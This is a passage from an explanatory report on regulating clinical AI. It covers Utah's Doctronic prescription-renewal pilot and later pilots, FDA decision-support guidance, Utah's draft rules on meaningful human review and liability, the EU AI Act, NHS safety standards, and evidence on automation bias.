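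Many people without a doctor have no prescription to renew, so they can't use the service. It is most useful to someone who has moved, lost their doctor or can't get an appointment before their tablets run out. Refusing such a patient a renewal also carries a risk, because abruptly stopping some of the listed drugs, such as the beta blocker propranolol, can cause harm within days. A safety comparison should therefore count harm from missed treatment as well as from wrong renewals. The state has not yet published figures for either.

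### Renewing without the medical record

Surescripts can show that a patient filled a prescription in March, but not that a hospital doctor told the patient in May to stop taking the drug. It also doesn't reliably show kidney function, blood pressure or a new pregnancy. Doctronic has to rely on the patient for this information. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important facts, though Doctronic at least asks its patients a fixed set of questions.

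The May memo listed three possible responses. The state could require Doctronic to obtain a patient's electronic record, or else arrange a free telehealth appointment, before the AI renews a prescription. It could require the company only to recommend one of these steps and record why a patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. Officials chose the second option because a strict requirement would exclude patients whose old clinic doesn't share records, and those patients may need the service most.

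Officials argued that the strict rule would add little safety, because the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The rest of the memo weakens this argument. In it, officials proposed that Doctronic should have current laboratory results before renewing several drugs still on the list. They also acknowledged that a patient's past results matter most in long-term treatment, and that emergency doctors and pharmacists, who often work without full records too, can at least talk to the patient in person. Accepting that some patients will decline to share records may be reasonable for an antihistamine, but it is much harder to defend for a drug whose safe dose depends on kidney function.

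### Drugs that need closer checks

Flecainide, one of the two heart-rhythm drugs that raised deaths among heart attack survivors, was the clearest example of a risky drug on the list. A patient may have started it safely and had a heart attack since. If the AI lacks this information, it may renew a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, officials proposed removing flecainide and similar rhythm drugs.

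For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, they proposed that the AI ask new questions before every renewal about bruising, blood in urine or stools, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days. A physician would have to see the patient at about 90 days, check their kidneys and confirm that they still needed the drug, then review the case twice a year.

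The proposals also bar the AI from renewing short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards, because the drug can raise blood sugar, thin the bones and suppress the body's own steroid production. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the salts in the blood, Doctronic would need a recent blood test and a physician visit at day 90.

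These rules are sensible and resemble the monitoring and stopping rules that Wan's plan lacked. But they are based on the boards' complaints rather than a systematic review of the list. The proposals don't cover ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list, or furosemide and spironolactone, two listed diuretics with risks similar to chlorthalidone's. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, later reported that one drug had been removed and the process for "certain drugs" had been clarified.

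### Who answers for a mistake

In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so the cap for a free renewal would be $200. Yet Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that Doctronic held malpractice insurance covering the AI to the same standard as a physician.

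Officials proposed in the May memo that the company delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. They reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgement that exposes a doctor to a malpractice claim. The later slides record changes to the terms "to clarify liability". Letting the pilot run for months before settling this was a serious oversight, because the state had already agreed not to discipline the named clinician and was relying on patients' right to sue.

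Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, still found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warned of scope creep, in which a company significantly changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Pavelle has said he hopes to add injected drugs, including GLP-1s for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The state's AI director must approve changes to the plan in writing, but the agreement sets no rule for when a software update would send the AI back to Phase One. Mello has since joined the state's advisory group on healthcare AI.

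Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania would treat such systems more like clinicians, requiring them to meet common standards before they can practise. Utah is considering a similar long-term approach, in which an AI would receive a licence after training and a supervised "digital residency". By November 2026 the state also had a draft law on medical AI.

### Refills, acne and pelvic floor therapy

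Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI renews existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does, and also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to assign a diagnosis and write an exercise plan for women with incontinence or other pelvic floor problems. Unlike either refill service, Nolla Health's AI can choose a patient's first prescription.

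Nolla's app scores acne from photographs of the face and picks one of eight creams or gels. These treatments carry less risk than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. They review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The company met with the Medical Licensing Board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the Board oversees the reviews.

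To advance, Nolla's AI must also agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that rules out a drug or requires a physician's immediate attention. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short of a 95% threshold, though its 97% after second opinions would have met it.

Still, 100 patients are a weak test. An AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach 95% by chance about 18% of the time. If 10 of the 100 patients had a hard stop and the AI caught all 10, its true miss rate for hard stops could still be as high as about a quarter. Reviewers could add invented patients with hard stops to get a better estimate without waiting for real ones.

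The program is growing quickly. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Legion Health's psychiatric refill service has run since April 2026 and covers 15 drugs for $19 a month, according to SocialMag's *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle*. The slides for the Board mention about 40 further proposals. The state will need people who can evaluate all of these. It had not published an independent evaluation of the first refill service by the time the new pilots started.

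### The FDA's position

Doctronic's system has had no federal review comparable to that of the insulin controllers. In January 2026 the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and told Politico the matter was outside its authority. By July the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah cannot waive federal law, which requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for these drugs and gives the FDA authority over medical devices. The state has promised not to enforce its own licensing rules, but it is unclear whether that makes the AI a licensed practitioner, so the pilot depends partly on federal regulators not intervening. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require companies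 like Doctronic to seek authorisation. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said that the state would look after its own authority and the FDA would work out its own position.

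## Rules on who must check an algorithm's medical decision

Doctronic works mainly under a contract with one state. General laws govern most other medical software, and they have to establish whether anyone must test the software before patients depend on it, who reviews its output, who can find out how it works, and who pays when it causes harm. The answer to one question can depend on the answer to another. In the United States, for example, some software can skip FDA review because a clinician is supposed to check its advice.

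### When software is a medical device

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support software from that definition. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance revised in January 2026 and reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It cannot analyse medical images or signals from a sensor or laboratory instrument. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, test result or published guideline. It must give recommendations to a health professional without directing what they do. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the decision does not rest mainly on the software.

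| What the software does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | Supports the doctor's decision |
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not enforce the device rules | Gives a single result, but a doctor has time to check it |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for an independent check |
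| Marks suspected polyps on video | Device | Analyses images |
| Sets insulin doses from continuous glucose readings | Device | Analyses a pattern of signals |
| Recommends a treatment to a patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients because Congress wrote it only for recommendations to professionals. That limit makes sense because most patients, unlike doctors, can't compare a recommendation with medical training and the rest of the record. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's summary page, confirms that its existing policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, though under some of them the agency leaves low-risk products alone. A chatbot company can also argue that its product isn't a device, because the definition depends on intended use. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT Health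 isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can choose to look beyond a disclaimer and consider how a company promotes its product.

The rule on urgent decisions also depends on enforcement. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when there is little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot be exempt from regulation as a medical device. By that reasoning, a sepsis alert seems to count as a device. Yet the FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, six years after Epic released its sepsis model to hospitals.

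### What the FDA loosened

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, consider the change for software that gives a single answer the most substantial. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still says that such software fails the conditions, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It can withdraw this policy at any time. For now, a program may name one antibiotic for a doctor to consider,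 for instance, if no other is appropriate.

If only one drug is suitable, listing two poor ones beside it would not help anybody. But if the software's developer wrongly judges that only one is suitable, the doctor never sees the alternative. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the new guidance but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

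Nobody outside the company has to check exempt software. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the data behind the algorithm and the results of its validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. But makers may choose another approach. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically. The 29 January guidance still lists the withdrawn document among the policies for patients' software.

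On 6 January the FDA also relaxed its policy on "general wellness" products. It had earlier told WHOOP, the fitness-band maker, that estimating blood pressure was inherently diagnostic. A wearable may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without FDA review if it is non-invasive, makes no medical claims, does not replace an authorised device and does not guide specific clinical action. Numbers that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the manufacturer can do the testing itself. The product may suggest seeing a professional but may not call a reading abnormal, a rule that Gonzalez and Newberger expect will confuse people. Someone copying Bryan Johnson could change their diet or supplements because of numbers that no regulator has checked. Dosing insulin from a watch's glucose estimate would be far more dangerous, and the FDA warned people against it in February 2024.

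Software that does need the FDA's authorisation may change within a year of the agency's review. Since December 2022, federal law has let a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, describing the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks it could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release those changes without a new submission. The maker of an insulin controller might plan to refit its glucose forecasts every year and release the new version only if it forecasts more accurately than the old one on data from new patients. It probably could not use the plan to stop asking users to enter their meals, because that would change how people are meant to use the device. Such plans don't help with accidents like the Omnipod app's lost decimal point, but they specify what testing an update needs, which Doctronic's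 agreement with Utah leaves open.

### Utah's definition of a meaningful review

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with state representative Dave Shallenberger, published draft wording for a law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the Office says it is "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system.

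An assistive system drafts a note or suggests a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to. A directive system follows a written protocol approved in advance and acts before any provider sees the decision. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe with no meaningful review. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under an agreement like Doctronic's, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says lasts for "a limited, supervised period".

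A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it and is free to change or reject it. The draft also lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review.

| Practice that does not count | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of outputs | The monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals in Doctronic's last phase |
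| Checking after the output has reached the patient | The review of renewals in Doctronic's second phase |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | A nurse ticks a box to show that the software produced a risk score |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | A refill goes to the pharmacy at 5 p.m. unless a doctor objects |
| Reviewing with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A doctor clears 200 refill requests over lunch |

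The later phases of Utah's own pilots would therefore not count as meaningful review. August AI's refill service also moves to retroactive review in its later phases, according to Holland & Knight. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The draft would still allow such designs, but companies could no longer present the review of a monthly sample as a doctor's supervision of each decision.

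The rule about workload is the most valuable of the five and the hardest to enforce. In an eight-hour day, a doctor can review 160 renewals at three minutes each, or 960 at 30 seconds each, which cuts the cost per renewal to a sixth. Somebody will have to decide at what point between three minutes and 30 seconds a review becomes too short to be meaningful, and that point will differ between a hay fever tablet and a blood thinner.

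### Oversight in the European Union and England

Under the European Union's AI Act, both the developer and the hospital have duties to ensure human oversight of high-risk AI. AI counts as high-risk if it needs outside certification as a medical device, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is named in the article. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

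Unlike Utah's definition, which requires a review of every output, Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene. A hospital could comply with Article 14 by having a trained doctor monitor a system that acts alone, provided the doctor can intervene. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces.

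European patients will also wait longer for these protections. The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The Act separately lists software that triages emergency patients, and the deadline for that software moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires a clinical safety case from the software's manufacturer, and DCB0160 requires one from the hospital or practice that introduces the software. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, and keep a hazard log. The log records how serious and how likely the harm from each hazard is, and what controls reduce it.

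For example, the manufacturer of a program that suggests antibiotic doses might list "dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys" as a hazard and name the prescriber's review as the control. The hospital would then have to consider whether its own prescribers can see the kidney results on the same screen, and whether a junior doctor covering four wards at night would check them. The hospital therefore has to examine the conditions in which errors happen, which it could avoid if it only had to promise human oversight in general terms. The weakness is that each organisation signs off its own safety case. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, whose 2018 versions predate medical chatbots.

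### Whether a reviewer makes the system safe

The conditions in the Pakistan trial of physicians using ChatGPT would probably have satisfied Utah's definition. The physicians had time, training and complete freedom to reject the advice, yet those who received flawed advice still did markedly worse. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, may not be enough either, since teaching Skitka's students about it did not reduce their omission errors.

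A doctor who catches half of a tool's errors and rarely rejects a right answer is well worth having. The danger is that a worse tool may be allowed into use because a doctor will check it. Suppose one tool works alone, has to pass a strict test, and is wrong in 1% of cases. Another skips the test because a doctor will review its output, and it is wrong in 3%. If the doctor catches half of those errors, 1.5% of patients still get a wrong decision, 50% more than with the tested tool. The doctor would have to catch two-thirds of the errors to make the two equally safe.

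These numbers are invented, but the exemption for decision support works similarly. A company can avoid FDA review if users can review its software's reasoning, without showing how many errors they catch. The guidance says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". England's standards come closest to requiring this evidence, since a manufacturer must verify that each control in its hazard log is effective. A hospital could test a control by planting known errors, as researchers do.

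### Who gets to see how the software works

A reviewer also needs to know what a tool can and cannot do. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. One reason is that providers need certified products to earn higher Medicare payments and avoid payment cuts.

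An earlier ONC rule, HTI-1, required certified records to give users a plain-language description, often called a model card, of the predictive tools supplied with them. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists contents such as who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and the data used to train and test it. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply.

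From 28 December 2026, a new rule, HTI-5, ends both that duty and a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers must still honor their contracts and follow applicable FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria; ONC had proposed removing 34. The US health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

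ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Few doctors probably open a model card during a consultation, so ONC may be right that the cards rarely changed a clinical decision. They are more useful to the committee that decides whether to install a tool. A clear description of the data behind Epic's first sepsis model could have warned hospitals that the model was trained on billing codes. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability (HTI-5)* called the requirements narrow but noted that few similar ones existed.

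Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain information about how a tool was built and how it performs before they deploy it, although federal rules would no longer require the health record's developer to supply that information. A large hospital group can insist on this in a contract, but a rural clinic may have little bargaining power. Each facility would also have to record the tool's current version and class, which patients it covers, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review that output. It would also have to record who is told about failures and who is legally responsible. Slides from the State of Utah had listed the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events as a gap. The draft would also require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026).

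### Who pays for a mistake

Under Utah's draft, clinicians would not breach the standard of care merely by using AI or by declining to use it. If a clinician acted on an output that turned out to be wrong, a court would presume that the clinician had met the standard unless something the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would not get this protection, including for how they chose, configured and monitored the system.

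This seems fair to a doctor who could not have known, but it also means that the doctor's defence is stronger the less the system discloses about how it works. A patient would then have to sue the hospital or the developer, which at least gives those two a reason to explain the system's decisions.

Under the draft, if a system acts before anyone reviews its decision, patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice, as they could a doctor. This means the developer and anyone else who can in practice configure the system or turn it off, possibly including a hospital. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, so a start-up's bankruptcy would not leave the patient with nothing. No agreement with the state could waive this liability. These rules would prevent a repeat of the long uncertainty over Doctronic's terms of service.

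The European Union relies more on product law. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient can claim for harm from a defect without proving that the developer was careless. The directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Each member country's own law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals.

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

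| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case involved no AI | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags were false alarms | 48.8% |

The AI's flag raised the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Knowing about the false alarms lowered it by 24 points. The jurors had good reason to consider false alarms, because a radiologist who acted on every flag would order many unnecessary tests. But a defence lawyer can only present a false alarm rate that has been measured and disclosed, and HTI-5 removes one of the duties to disclose a tool's performance.

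A second study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, compared ways of reading scans with AI. About 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, while 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan both times may also protect against automation bias, although the second reading takes time.

These participants read a short case without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. The *NEJM AI* jurors also judged a doctor who had rejected a correct flag, not one who had accepted a wrong one. Even so, a doctor in Utah might conclude that agreeing with the AI is legally safer, because the draft would often protect doctors who follow bad advice and jurors may punish those who override good advice. That would give doctors a reason to defer to the AI even when they trust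 their own judgement more.

### The case for lighter rules

Requiring a clinician to review every output would make closed-loop insulin delivery impossible, which randomised trials support. Reviews take time and money, and making patients wait for a doctor does little for those who can't see one. Omaar (2026), in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, argues for supervised pilots instead of restrictions because "avoiding AI is not the same as making it safe". This is a strong argument for allowing pilots, but they need to measure what happens to patients, and Utah's first pilot did little of this when it began.

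Critics also say that the FDA went beyond the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints, including from the chairman of the Senate's health committee, that the 2022 guidance added conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. For example, the exemption Congress wrote does not mention urgency. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the objections that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA has little evidence for its concern about automation bias. The experiments with planted errors provide stronger evidence for automation bias in general than for the claim that urgency makes it worse, because time pressure made the errors of Rosbach's pathologists larger but no more frequent.

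The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, would license the company behind an AI as a new kind of healthcare provider. The AI could diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case, but the bill would require insurance, the patient's informed consent and a right to human review. The bill recognises a provider–patient relationship, which Doctronic's terms denied. Its standard for a full licence is also sensible, since the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

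Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that if the state fails to decide within 90 days, the company automatically receives a two-year provisional licence on its own sworn statement. This is the proposal's weak point, because an understaffed agency could license a system that nobody outside the company had tested. Insurance would compensate some injured patients, but only after the harm. Legislatures in Idaho and Iowa did not pass earlier versions of the proposal.

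Companies also complain, with some justice, about having to follow different rules in each state. More than 280 bills on AI in healthcare came before state legislatures in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that nobody yet knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm. A single national standard would be simpler, but setting one would also require deciding how much accuracy is enough, which depends on what the algorithm misses and the consequences of its false alarms.

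Congress may address the matter through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026 and took comments until 1 December. The draft would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Utah's draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement. The Medicare test could fund the large outcome studies that the state pilots lack, if Medicare made those studies a condition of payment. If it only paid a fee for each renewal, companies would earn more by approving more renewals.
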